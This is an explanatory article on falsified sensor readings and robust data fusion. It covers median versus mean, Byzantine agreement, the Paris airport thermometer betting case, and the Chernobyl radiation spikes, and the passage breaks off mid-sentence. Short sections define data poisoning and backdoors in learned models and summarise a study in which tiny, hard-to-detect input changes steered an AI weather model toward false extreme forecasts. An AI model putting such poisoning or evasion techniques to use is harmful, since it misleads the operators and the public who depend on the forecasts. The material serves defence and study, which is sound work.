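# Attacks on sensor and agent networks through false readings and poisoned training data

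## How many readings become one decision, and where an attacker can interfere

A sensor network is a group of devices that measure something in the physical world and send their measurements to a computer. Weather services, power companies, building managers and makers of navigation apps rely on such networks. A node is any member that reports data, such as a thermometer, a phone, a car, a robot or a software agent. In a centralised network, the nodes report to a fusion centre, the computer that combines their reports into one estimate or decision, such as the temperature of a building or whether to issue a storm warning. Combining many reports usually improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel, but it also makes the result depend on devices that the operator cannot watch and may not own.

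An attacker can exploit that dependence by falsifying reports, inventing nodes, or corrupting the data that the system's models learn from. Research on these attacks draws on two older fields: robust statistics, which studies how to estimate a quantity when some observations are badly wrong, and the theory of fault-tolerant computing, which studies how machines can agree when some of them malfunction in arbitrary ways. Each field provides a rule for how many bad nodes a network can tolerate.

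### The path of a reading

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes how land stations, sea buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites feed one global estimate of the atmosphere, with satellites supplying nearly 90% of the data. The readings rarely fall on the grid points that a forecasting model needs, so a step called data assimilation searches for the state of the grid that best fits both the new readings and a short-term forecast from earlier ones. The forecasting model runs forward from that state, and a warning service acts on the forecast. The same estimates later become training data, and Google's forecasting model GenCast was trained on ERA5, an archive of estimates made by data assimilation.

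The comparison with a short-term forecast uses a residual, as many defences do. A residual is the difference between a reading and what a model of the system predicts for it. If the model predicts 16.2 °C at a station and the station reports 22 °C, the residual is 5.8 °C, and the operator has a reason to distrust the report.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) distinguishes three points of attack on the way to the fusion centre: what the sensors observe, the sensors themselves, and the links that carry their reports. Attacking the first requires no computer skills. *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) gives the example of a building that turns on its air conditioning when the average room temperature passes a threshold. An occupant who likes the cold can hold a cigarette lighter under one sensor,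 raising its reading by hundreds of degrees and pushing the average past the threshold. A tamper-proof case would not prevent this, because the sensor is working correctly.

An attacker who controls a sensor can choose each report freely. Sometimes the attacker is the sensor's owner. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, a paper on mobile devices, warns that users can easily fabricate readings, for example to falsify a location. Security researchers usually plan for the worst case, a Byzantine node, which may report anything, including lies coordinated with other nodes. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presents the problem as a story about generals besieging a city, some of them traitors. A faulty chip can make a device Byzantine without any attacker, and a defence that withstands coordinated lies also withstands random faults.

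An attacker on the link can alter or block reports. Kallas points out that such an attacker may not know what the sensor observed, which makes it harder to compose a plausible false report. An attacker can also target the fusion centre. Wagner assumes that the centre stays trustworthy, because an operator has few such machines and can lock them up. That assumption is reasonable for one building, but all the combining rules discussed below depend on it, because no rule helps once an attacker controls the computer that applies it.

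In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many separate nodes without tampering with any existing device. Whether this works depends mainly on how hard it is to create new identities, which matters most for networks that anyone with a phone can join.

The last point of attack comes after the decision, in the stored readings that an operator uses to train a model. False data injection means replacing or adding readings so that the combined estimate is wrong. Data poisoning means corrupting the data or updates from which a model learns, so that the trained model errs. Updates matter in federated learning, where many devices improve one shared model without handing over their raw data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also separates attacks during training from attacks on a model already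 in use. A backdoor involves both stages. It is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, so the attacker normally needs to control some training data to plant it and some later input to trigger it.

One false reading can also serve both purposes. Suppose an operator retrains a model every month to learn what is normal for each thermometer in a hall. An attacker raises one sensor's reports by 0.2 °C a day. After thirty days the sensor reports 22 °C where the air is at 16 °C, and no daily change was large enough to attract attention. If the model gives most weight to recent readings, it now predicts close to 22 °C for that sensor. The false reading therefore has a small residual, and a correct reading of 16 °C would look like a fault.

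### The mean and the median

Nine of ten thermometers read 16 °C, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, reports 22 °C. The mean is (9 × 16 + 22) / 10 = 16.6 °C. The median, which is the middle value when the reports are sorted (or the average of the middle two when their number is even, as here), is 16 °C. If the attacker reports 116 °C instead, the mean rises to 26 °C but the median stays at 16 °C.

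In a network of n nodes, raising one report by d raises the mean by d/n, so an attacker who wants to raise the mean of ten nodes by ten degrees adds a hundred to one report. Wagner stresses that better communication protocols cannot fix this, because the weakness is in the function the fusion centre computes. The sum, the maximum and the minimum have the same weakness. A count is more robust if the fusion centre accepts only a 0 or a 1 from each node, because an attacker with three nodes can then change the total by at most three.

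The breakdown point of a combining rule is the share of corrupted reports beyond which an attacker can push the result to any value. Four rules compare as follows when applied to the hall.

| Combining rule | All ten report 16 | One reports 22 | One reports 116 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 16.6 | 26 | 0 |
| Maximum | 16 | 22 | 116 | 0 |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest report | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1/10 |
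| Median | 16 | 16 | 16 | close to 1/2 in a large network |

The fusion centre could instead keep the mean but cap extreme values. If it caps every report at 40 °C, the attacker can do the most damage by reporting 40 °C, which makes the mean 18.4 °C. That is lower than 26 °C but still high enough to switch on a cooling system. A tighter cap limits the attacker further, but it also hides genuine extremes, and Wagner finds no way around this trade-off within the method.

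When no readings are falsified and errors follow a normal distribution, the median's typical error is about 1.25 times that of the mean. An operator therefore needs roughly 157 nodes with a median to match the accuracy of 100 with a mean. That seems acceptable for many uses, although a network of expensive instruments may not have the spare nodes.

### Two counting rules

If there are f liars, the median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as at least 2f + 1 reports arrive. When exactly 2f + 1 reports are sorted, the median is at position f + 1, so f + 1 reports, including the median itself, are at or below it. At most f of these are lies, so at least one honest reading is at or below the median. By the same argument, at least one honest reading is at or above it.

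The guarantee that the median stays within the range of honest readings can be weak. Suppose five honest thermometers read 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18, and four compromised ones report 100. The median of these nine reports (exactly 2 × 4 + 1) is 18, the highest honest reading and two degrees above the honest median. With a fifth compromised thermometer, the median becomes 59, the average of 18 and 100. The guarantee is therefore most useful when honest nodes agree closely.

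The rule also assumes that an attacker can't easily increase f. In the hall with nine honest thermometers and one compromised one, an attacker who registers nine invented thermometers controls ten of the nineteen reports. If all ten report the same value, that value becomes the median. A shared weakness has the same effect, since a single successful attack can compromise most of the nodes if they received the same faulty software update.

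A stricter rule applies when nodes must agree among themselves and a dishonest node can send different values to different recipients. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with unsigned messages, tolerating f dishonest nodes requires at least 3f + 1 nodes in total. Agreement here means that all honest recipients act on the same value and that, if the sender is honest, this is the value it sent.

Three nodes are too few to tolerate even one that sends false messages. Suppose node C sends A and B a command to open or shut a set of vents, and A and B then compare the commands they received.

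1. C is honest and sends "open" to both. B lies, and tells A that C sent "shut". A must open its vents, because C is honest and sent "open".
2. C lies, sending "open" to A and "shut" to B. B truthfully tells A that C sent "shut".

In both cases, A receives "open" from C and a message from B claiming that C sent "shut". Since A cannot tell the cases apart and must open in the first, it also opens in the second. By the same reasoning, B, which received "shut" from C, must shut. In the second case, two honest nodes therefore do opposite things.

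A fourth node, D, removes the ambiguity. Each listener passes on what C sent, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If D is the liar, A holds "open" from C, "open" by way of B, and a lie from D, so the majority is correct. If C is the liar, A, B and D honestly exchange what they received, so each holds the same three values and gets the same majority.

The general rule follows by contradiction. Suppose some method let 3f nodes agree despite f liars. Three computers could then each simulate f of those nodes. One lying computer would control only f simulated nodes, so the method would still work and the three computers would reach agreement despite one liar. The vents example shows that this is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also show that approximate agreement, where the honest nodes need only come within a fixed margin of one another, is just as hard as exact agreement.

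A single trustworthy fusion centre avoids the stricter rule, because each node reports only to the centre and so cannot send conflicting readings to different recipients. Networks without a centre face a harder problem, which researchers are still working on. *Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations*, by Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues, presents methods that let nodes estimate approximate quantiles and means by exchanging messages with one another, even while an adversary corrupts part of the process.

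### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a short code that a node computes from a report and a secret key. Every node can check the signature, but no other node can feasibly produce it. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed the report and that nobody altered the report on the way. If the signed report includes a sequence number, nodes can also reject an old report that an attacker sends again.

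Signatures relax the second counting rule. If C signs both "open" and "shut", A and B can show each other the two messages. Only C could have signed them, so both know C is lying and fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues prove that with unforgeable signatures, honest nodes can agree no matter how many others lie.

A reading can be false even if its signature is valid. If an attacker holds a cigarette lighter under a thermometer, the thermometer signs the false reading with its genuine key, and the signature passes every check. An attacker who captures a node can usually sign false readings with its key too. Wagner assumes that every node has a secure channel, and notes that this leaves only the question of whether the endpoints are trustworthy.

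Agreement has the same limit. Lamport and colleagues note that their method ensures only that all processors use the same input, which may be meaningless if the input device is faulty. Their remedy is to use several input devices, such as several radars instead of one. The system can then take the median of their readings, but this again requires a majority of honest measurements.

Some designs protect readings closer to the point of measurement. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* proposes two ways of making a mobile device's readings trustworthy. Protection inside the device can block an app that invents a location, but it cannot stop an attacker from changing the temperature of the air around a thermometer.

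### Why honest data leaves room for lies

The examples so far have been easy for the defender because the honest thermometers agreed. Real measurements are noisy, which makes false readings harder to detect. Wagner accepts this and aims only to keep an attacker's influence small compared with the random error already in the result. That is probably good enough for a building's average temperature.

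It may not be good enough when the fusion centre feeds a complicated model. Imgrund and colleagues tested this in simulation on GenCast. They picked 100 populous places and random dates in 2022, then altered the model's input two days ahead to try to make it forecast extreme weather. They capped the added noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the normal mismatch between a short-term forecast and the assimilated state. On average, false extremes of wind and temperature needed about 0.08%, and false extremes of rain less than 0.05%. At the cap, the attack added 24.6 °C to the forecast temperature, or 221 mm of rain over twelve hours. In another test, it moved the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. The detection rate stayed below 3.1% even under ideal conditions for the defender. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Forecasting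 Fails* that small changes to the starting conditions could steer AI forecasts towards chosen targets.

The attacker in the simulation knew the model completely, which is plausible because developers publish many such models. But Imgrund and colleagues altered the assimilated grid directly. They estimate that the change is smaller than one satellite's share of the error, on the basis that about a hundred satellites contribute. The experiment does not establish whether someone who controls one satellite could produce such an exact pattern after assimilation has mixed its data with data from other sources.

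The weather attack exposes a gap in the counting rules. Wagner distinguishes large errors in a few observations from small errors in many. The median defends against the first kind, but this attack spreads tiny errors across the whole grid, so there is no outlier to discard.

Drift gives the attacker still more room. Thermometers lose calibration with age, so an operator must tolerate some disagreement to avoid constant alarms. If the hall's operator accepts any residual under 1 °C, the attacker can falsify a reading by 0.9 °C indefinitely. A stricter test raises more false alarms. In a network of 1,000 nodes that report every minute, a test that wrongly flags one genuine reading in 10,000 raises 144 false alarms a day, and the staff will probably stop checking them.

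Missing readings can break the first counting rule, because it applies to the reports that arrive. Ten nodes satisfy the rule when three of them send false readings. But if the attacker also jams the radio links of five honest nodes, three of the five reports that arrive are false, and the attacker can set the median. Lamport and colleagues show that a receiver has to rely on a time limit to detect a missing report, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that stay roughly in step despite drift.

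An outlying reading can also reflect a real local difference. If nine sensors in a hall report 16 °C and one reports 116 °C, someone may be holding a cigarette lighter to that sensor, or there may be a fire in its corner. The median is 16 °C either way, which is fine for controlling the heating, but a fire alarm that relied on it would miss a real fire. No combining rule can distinguish the two cases from those ten numbers alone, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a smoke detector or a second thermometer in the same corner.

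Second thermometers cost money, and Wagner describes networks of hundreds or thousands of cheap, low-power devices, placed where the operator cannot guard them and too cheap for strong tamper-resistant cases. Power and bandwidth also limit the protocols. In the unsigned method of Lamport and colleagues, the number of messages needed to agree on a single value grows as (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1), where n is the number of nodes and f is the number of liars. Four nodes with one liar need 6 messages, and seven nodes with two liars need 120.

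All of these limits come from the lack of ground truth, the actual state of the world. A fusion centre's only information about the temperature of the hall is the nodes' reports. It can compare a node's reports with those of other nodes or with a model's prediction, but an attacker who controls enough nodes, or who has trained the model, also controls what the reports are compared with. Forecasters do eventually learn the truth, but if a false forecast predicts that a hurricane will hit somewhere else, they may learn it only at landfall, two days after residents needed the warning.

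## The suspected tampering with a Paris airport thermometer, April 2026

On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris suddenly rose by several degrees and then fell back. Users of Polymarket, a website that takes bets on real events, had staked money on the day's highest temperature, and a few of them won thousands of dollars. Météo-France, the French weather service, runs the station and reported suspected tampering to the police. If someone did heat the sensor, they used the method from Wagner's example of the cigarette lighter and the air conditioning, and their motive was money.

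### What the station recorded and what bettors won

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives the most detailed readings, taken from the station's data. The temperature jumped by 4 °C on 6 April and by 5 °C on 15 April, each time to the highest value of the day. On 15 April it had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9 °C before it rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

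Accounts of the peak on 6 April differ. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, gives 22 °C for both days. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, the winning bet on 6 April was on 21 °C. The bets use whole degrees, so a peak between the two values could explain both figures. In *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, Mealha (2026) dates the second spike to 19 April, probably confusing it with the day Polymarket switched to another airport's thermometer.

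The reported winnings vary much more. The best documented figure is a profit of $21,398 on 15 April, which NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) attributes to a single account. The largest comes from the Irish Examiner's *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets*.

| Day | Bet | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
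| 6 April | $735 on 21 °C | nearly $14,000 | DL News |
| 6 April | above 21 °C, stake not given | almost €30,000 | Mealha |
| 15 April | $119 against 18 °C | $21,398 profit | NPR |
| 15 April | $500 on 22 °C | more than $3,000 | DL News |
| 15 April | three accounts on 19 °C | more than $280,000 | Irish Examiner |

Mealha's figure may cover both days, since Kennedy and colleagues report wins of $14,000 and $20,000, which total about €29,000. The $280,000 claim, as worded, does not fit the other reports, because a bet on exactly 19 °C would have lost if the day's official maximum was 22 °C.

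A Polymarket share pays $1 if the chosen outcome occurs, so its price roughly shows how likely bettors think that outcome is. The account that won $21,398 from $119 paid about half a cent a share, implying a chance of around 1 in 180. The account that turned $500 into $3,000 paid up to 17 cents. Someone watching the live readings might have bought at that price after they began to rise, so a winning bet does not prove that the bettor tampered with the thermometer.

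### One station and one maximum

Accrue's *Highest temperature in Paris on March 4?* (2026) reproduces the rules of a typical contract from before the incident. That contract settled on the day's highest temperature at Charles de Gaulle, as shown on the website Wunderground. Orrery (2026) reproduces rules from April that specified whole degrees and excluded revisions made after the day's data became final.

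These rules relied on a single node, so they lacked the main protection of a sensor network, which is the ability to compare readings between nodes. They also used the maximum of the day's readings, a statistic with a breakdown point of zero. If a station reports every minute, one false reading out of the day's 1,440 can decide the bet. If the bets had been on the day's mean temperature, a 5 °C error lasting 12 minutes would have changed the result by only 0.04 °C.

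Settling bets on the maximum also gives an attacker a reason to wait until evening. By then the genuine maximum is almost certain, so shares in every higher temperature are very cheap. Both spikes came in the evening, which fits this motive but doesn't establish it.

### How people noticed, and what the evidence supports

Outsiders noticed the spikes first. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both to Météo-France. Some Polymarket traders questioned the results, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses a threshold, without requiring proof of loss. Hallali told Insurance Journal that this work required close monitoring of the airport station. The anomaly therefore came to light partly because other people also had a financial stake in the thermometer's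 readings.

The strongest evidence for tampering was that no other station in the area recorded a similar spike, according to an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps cited by NPR. A warm air mass would normally affect more than one station.

The fall in humidity also suggests that the air at the station was really heated, though it does not point to any particular device or person. Heating air without adding water lowers its relative humidity. Air at 16.9 °C and 60% humidity, for example, would drop to about 44% at 21.9 °C. A heat source near the instruments would both raise the temperature and lower the humidity, whereas altering only the temperature figure in a file would leave the humidity as it was.

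A faulty instrument can also produce an isolated jump, but Météo-France's technicians inspected the station before the agency went to the police. The agency told DL News that it based its complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on sensor data, but it has not explained what those findings were. In its complaint to the airport's gendarmerie, the agency alleges tampering with an automated data processing system. The Irish Examiner reports that a cybercrime division is investigating.

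The hairdryer in many headlines is a guess from online forums, where bettors also shared an AI-generated picture of a man aiming one at a weather station. Hallali considers the idea feasible because a portable heat source held near the housing for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees, but that doesn't show that anyone used one.

None of these reports names a suspect or mentions an arrest. In mid-May, the historian Jamie Pietruska still described the tampering as alleged in *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, according to *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026), but the order is not evidence of what happened at the thermometer.

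### Four checks on a temperature reading

Weather services commonly screen readings with four automatic checks. A range check flags values outside fixed limits, and a step check flags a change that is too large for the time it took. A persistence check flags a reading that stays the same for too long, as when a sensor sticks. A neighbour check compares a station's readings with those from nearby stations.

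| Check | 5 °C jump in 12 minutes | Steady 1 °C bias |
|---|---|---|
| Range | passes | passes |
| Step | depends on the limit | passes |
| Persistence | passes | passes |
| Neighbours | fails | usually passes |

The range check would not have flagged the 21.9 °C reading on 15 April, which was warm for the month but possible. Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* (2026) for the airport station gives an average daily maximum of 15.8 °C for April and a record of 28.6 °C.

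The step check might have caught the rise, depending on its settings. If the temperature rose steadily, 5 °C in 12 minutes is about 0.4 °C a minute, which would pass a limit of 3 °C between one-minute readings. A limit of 4 °C over 12 minutes would catch it. But a thunderstorm can cool the air just as quickly, so a tight limit also flags genuine weather. An operator could set a stricter limit for rises after sunset, when the air normally cools.

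A neighbour check can subtract the median of several nearby stations from each station's reading and correct for the usual differences between sites, so that the results for untampered readings average zero. Suppose these results have a standard deviation (typical spread) of 0.8 °C, and the operator flags anything more than three standard deviations from zero, or 2.4 °C. If the results follow a normal distribution, the check flags about one untampered reading in 370.

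A jump of 5 °C is 6.25 standard deviations, far beyond the limit. Even if the station would otherwise have read 1 °C below its neighbours, the remaining difference of 4 °C would still exceed the limit. A bias of 1 °C is only 1.25 standard deviations, and about one in five untampered readings deviates by at least that much. The check would flag only about 4% of readings with this bias.

The operator can find a persistent bias by averaging daily differences, but this does not work for a bias that lasts only one afternoon. The mean of 30 independent daily differences has a standard deviation of 0.8/√30, or about 0.15 °C, so a constant bias of 1 °C becomes obvious within a month. The operator still has to work out whether an attacker or an ageing sensor caused it.

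Raising the reading by 1 °C for one afternoon is enough to move the result of a whole-degree bet to the next outcome. The attacker would probably win less that way, because other bettors consider the next degree fairly likely and its shares cost more. Betting on the 15 April spike paid so well because the spike was so improbable, which also made it easy to notice.

### Moving the bets to Le Bourget

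Paris-Le Bourget airport is a natural choice for this check. Its station is about 9 km from the one at Charles de Gaulle, according to the coordinates on Météo-France's sheet for Le Bourget, and its average April maximum is 16.1 °C, only 0.3 °C higher. Polymarket replaced one station with the other, though it could have used the two to check each other.

The contract for 16 April, the day after the second spike, still relied on Charles de Gaulle, according to the copy of its rules published by Struct (2026). The bets used Le Bourget from 19 April, and Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 16°C on April 21?* (2026) shows that the new contracts also took the maximum temperature from a single station. Polymarket let the earlier results stand and gave no refunds, according to Mealha and Irish Examiner.

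This response removed a suspect instrument but left the weakness in place, and it gave bettors a reason to tamper with readings at another working airport instead. Hallali warned in Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use such readings for takeoffs and landings, so a false one can be dangerous. Someone who wants to win a bet may not care about that risk, which falls on people who never agreed to the contract.

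It would be better to settle the contract on the median of the readings from three stations. If two stations have a maximum of 18 °C and a third, heated one shows 22 °C, the median is 18 °C, whereas the mean is 19.3 °C and would still change the result. An attacker would have to heat two thermometers at different sites on the same day. The change would cost almost nothing, because the stations already exist and only the contract has to be rewritten. It would not help against someone who could alter all three readings on a shared server, the kind of falsification that researchers suspect in the Chernobyl radiation readings of February 2022. It also would not help pilots, who need the temperature at a particular runway and would benefit more from a second thermometer there.

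Another option is to delay payment until someone has checked the data. Polymarket has moved slightly in this direction. By late May, contracts could not settle until the first reading of the following day, according to Accrue (2026). The rules in Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* (2026) also give Wunderground's table of daily observations priority over its summary of the day's high and low if the two disagree, but Le Bourget is still the only station. A short wait achieves little unless someone uses it to compare stations. Nine days passed between the two April spikes, and betting on the same thermometer continued throughout. An automatic comparison with neighbouring stations could have raised an alarm within minutes, but the contract would also have needed a rule for settling the bets, such as using the neighbours' median or returning the stakes.

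Of these measures, only fences and cameras would make a false reading harder to produce, and they would protect aviation as well as bettors. Struct lists $196 in fees on $78,000 of trading in one outcome for 16 April, which would not buy much security, so the cost would probably fall on the airport or on Météo-France. Irish Examiner points out that Météo-France has no say in whether its readings settle bets. For the bets alone, a median of several stations with an automatic check before payment seems the best value.

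### When insiders have the motive

Guarding a weather station does not stop people with authorized access from falsifying its readings. In the 1920s, as Pietruska recounts in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gamblers in the United States offered government weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify hourly temperatures. In St. Louis, some gamblers altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to newspaper offices, and the Weather Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures. That was a sensible check against tampering in transit, but it could not detect a false figure that a bribed official had written from the start.

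An official target can create the same incentive to tamper with sensors as gambling does. In Xi'an, China, a district's air-quality readings counted towards the assessment of local environmental officials. In early 2016 Li Sen, who ran the district's monitoring station, kept a key to a nationally supervised air monitor and noted its computer password. Li and several colleagues repeatedly entered the site and stuffed cotton yarn into the sampler, which filtered out some of the pollution before it could be measured. A court convicted them in 2017 of damaging a computer information system. French police are investigating a very similar offence in the Paris case, although the suspected interference in both cases was physical.

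A larger case followed in the city of Linfen. In 2018 a court convicted Zhang Wenqing, the former head of the city's environmental bureau, and 15 others of interfering with six monitoring stations about a hundred times in a year, for example by blocking the samplers or spraying water around them. Each act made the air look somewhat cleaner for a while, which is harder to tell from the effect of real weather than a 5 °C jump. Taking the median across the city's stations would have offered little protection, because the group could reach most of the monitors.

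## The Chernobyl radiation readings of February 2022

On 24 and 25 February 2022, the first two days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the public map of the exclusion zone around the Chernobyl nuclear power plant showed radiation jumping at dozens of places, in one case to 576 times the normal level. Later measurements make it very unlikely that this radiation existed, but nobody has proved where the false readings came from. One server handled the readings of more than 60 radiation detectors in the zone, so anyone who controlled it could have falsified them all, whereas the officials in Linfen had to visit six stations to falsify the city's air readings.

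### One server behind 66 detectors

*Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (Wood, Beresford and colleagues, 2023) counts 67 gamma detectors in the network, 66 of them working when the invasion began. Most stand in the 2,600 km² Ukrainian part of the exclusion zone. The detectors measure the rate at which a person standing there would receive a radiation dose, in microsieverts per hour (µSv/h). Normal levels vary widely by location. In RBC-Ukraine's *Chornobyl catastrophe 40 years later* (2026), the head of Ecocentre, the state enterprise that runs the network, gives normal levels of 0.09 µSv/h for a checkpoint at the zone's exit and 4.9 µSv/h for one of the water intake stations.

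Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?* (2023), by Ruben Santamarta, the security researcher who runs the website, traces how a reading travelled from a detector to the public map. Each detector runs on batteries, averages the dose rate over an hour, stores the result in its own memory and sends it by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl. Software on a server there processed the readings and passed them to the map. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Ukraine's nuclear regulator normally received them too.

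A detector whose reading exceeds its alarm level switches from reporting hourly to reporting every two minutes, so a real emergency should produce many closely spaced readings. The radio link is one-way, so the operator could not request another reading to check a surprising one.

### Fourteen hours of spikes

Russian troops entered the zone at about 11:00 on 24 February and held the power plant by 17:00. The regulator said it lost control of the zone's nuclear facilities at 20:30. Ten minutes later, seven detectors reported raised radiation levels. Reversemode lists 63 spikes from 42 detectors, at only 13 distinct times.

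| Time | Spikes | Highest reading (µSv/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, 20:40 | 7 | 8.8 |
| 21:50 | 10 | 65.5 |
| 22:20 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 23:05 to 23:50 | 12, at three times | 8.0 |
| 25 February, 00:01 to 00:20 | 5, at four times | 10.2 |
| 09:20 | 10 | 60.5 |
| 10:40 | 9 | 93.0 |
| 10:50 | 1 | 32.3 |

A person exposed to 93 µSv/h would reach the usual annual limit for the public, 1,000 µSv, in about 11 hours. The early spikes were much smaller, and most of the first seven were about three times the normal level.

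Wood and colleagues count 39 detectors with spikes, while Reversemode counts 42. Wood and colleagues took their data from SaveEcoBot, a website that copied the public map, and Reversemode found three more detectors on a second copy, which probably explains the gap. Wood and colleagues date the first spike to 12:30 on 24 February, at the Chapaievka detector, but Reversemode lists what looks like the same reading at 23:30. The difference matters because a spike at 12:30 would have come before the regulator lost control.

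Most of the detectors stopped reporting after their readings spiked. Wood and colleagues count 30 that stopped immediately and another nine whose readings returned to normal within three hours before they stopped too. The map stopped updating after 10:50 on 25 February. The 55 detectors that reported again between 28 February and 2 March all showed normal levels.

The IAEA reassured the public on the basis of incomplete figures. The regulator had sent it readings from six detectors, the highest 9.46 µSv/h, and the agency judged that these posed no danger. According to Zetter (2023), in *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*, the map had already shown more than 90 µSv/h when the agency published that assessment. A Finnish radiation inspector told Zetter that levels above 100 µSv/h for more than 48 hours would normally trigger an evacuation.

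### Three explanations compared

Dust, radio interference and fabricated data would each leave different traces.

| | Dust from vehicles | Interference at the base station | Fabrication on the server | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring detectors | rise together near busy roads | no pattern on the ground | any pattern | some rose while their neighbours did not |
| Timing | rises as convoys pass | scattered, with many lost reports | any timing, including batches | 63 spikes at 13 times |
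| Later ground survey | perhaps some displaced contamination | nothing new | nothing new | nothing new |
| Return to normal | gradual, as dust settles | when interference stops | when false readings stop | in 20 minutes at one detector |

A fourth explanation, a leak from the plant, conflicts with the first two rows of the table. The wind blew at no more than 6.4 km/h, so it would have taken almost five hours to carry radioactive material 30 km. Yet readings from detectors tens of kilometres apart rose in the same minute, and the largest relative increase was at Ladyzhychi, about 30 km from the plant.

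### Dust from military vehicles

The first official account, reported at the time in DT Next's *Ukraine reports higher but "not critical" Chernobyl radiation*, blamed heavy military equipment for lifting radioactive dust into the air. The soil still contains caesium-137 from the 1986 accident, which makes this sound plausible, but that caesium already accounts for most of the normal reading. Vehicles can only lift it into the air, where less soil shields the detector from it.

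Wood and colleagues calculated how far dust could raise a detector's reading, using assumptions that favoured the dust theory. They supposed that the top 3 cm of soil within 50 m of the detector rose into the lowest 2 m of air and stayed there for an hour, and that the dust blocked no radiation. The reading would rise to 2.2 times its normal level, or to 3 times if the detector stood on a concrete base. When they allowed for the radiation that such thick dust would absorb, the increase disappeared.

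That rules out dust as the cause of the large spikes, but does not by itself rule it out for the threefold ones at 20:40. The timing also does not fit dust. A video shows a convoy passing near the Kopachi detector on the afternoon of 24 February, but Reversemode points out that this detector spiked only at 09:20 the next morning. Heavy traffic is unlikely at Ladyzhychi, which lies on a minor road that leads to only one other place.

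The detector network had also reported nothing abnormal during a much bigger dust event in April 2020, when forest fires burned a third of the Ukrainian zone and a dust storm followed.

A ground survey later confirmed the conclusion. Between June and December 2022, an international team led by the regulator and its technical centre measured radiation in the zone, including at spots where detectors had spiked, despite the danger from landmines. The team published its results as *Preliminary assessment of the radiological consequences of the hostile military occupation* (2023). According to Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024), the team found essentially the same levels as before the invasion and called the dust theory "barely plausible". That judgement carries some weight because the regulator had itself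 relayed the theory in 2022. The team left the cause open and recommended further research.

The technical centre also surveyed two communities that Russian troops had occupied, looking for radioactive material carried out of the zone, and found no contamination, as Babel's *Radiation safety experts investigated two communities of the Kyiv region* reported. That result is weak evidence about the spikes, since it concerns a different way of spreading material.

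### Radio interference

Armies use radar and jammers, which emit strong radio waves that can disturb electronics. If these waves had disturbed the detectors directly, nearby detectors should have reacted together, and detectors in other parts of Ukraine where fighting took place should have reacted too. Wood and colleagues found neither pattern. They preferred another explanation, first proposed in an April 2022 draft of their paper, that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the detectors' signals. All the reports passed through that station, so the errors would not have to follow a geographic pattern.

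The main supporting evidence from Wood and colleagues is a cable-connected detector in the town of Slavutych that showed no rise. An older network of 28 cable-connected detectors, 27 of them in the zone, was supposed to remain as a backup, and 27 detectors in the newer network showed no spike. The similarity suggests that the detectors without spikes may have been the ones with cables, but Wood and colleagues could not establish which sites still had working cables. Every detector they counted as free of spikes had also stopped reporting by 01:00 on 25 February, before the largest spikes, so it is unknown whether those detectors would have stayed normal.

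A more basic problem with the hypothesis is that interference with a digital signal usually destroys a message and rarely turns one valid number into another. This is because each message carries a checksum, a short code computed from its contents that the receiver uses to detect damage. Reversemode reports that this network's radio protocol uses checksums too. If the checksum has 16 bits, a randomly garbled message passes the check about once in 65,536 attempts. The 66 detectors each send one message an hour, or 1,584 a day in total, so even if interference garbled every one, the base station would accept a false reading on average once in 41 days. Interference therefore would not explain 63 false readings in 14 hours, many of them at the same minute.

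Interference could still account for some of the silence. It is a poor explanation for the high values.

### Fabrication on the server

Reversemode concludes that someone probably inserted false readings at the server and blocked the genuine ones that followed. The map showed each detector's last reading until a new one arrived, so one false value could keep a location marked red for hours.

The record from the Pozharne Depo detector fits this explanation better than a real rise in radiation. The detector reported 1.76 µSv/h at 20:00, 8.79 at 20:40 and 1.76 again at 21:00. The 20:40 reading exceeded its alarm level of 4.8, so the detector should have started reporting every two minutes, but the nine reports due before 21:00 are missing. If it had stayed in hourly mode despite the alarm, the 21:00 figure would be an average that included the spike, and even two minutes at 8.79 would have raised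 that average to about 2.0.

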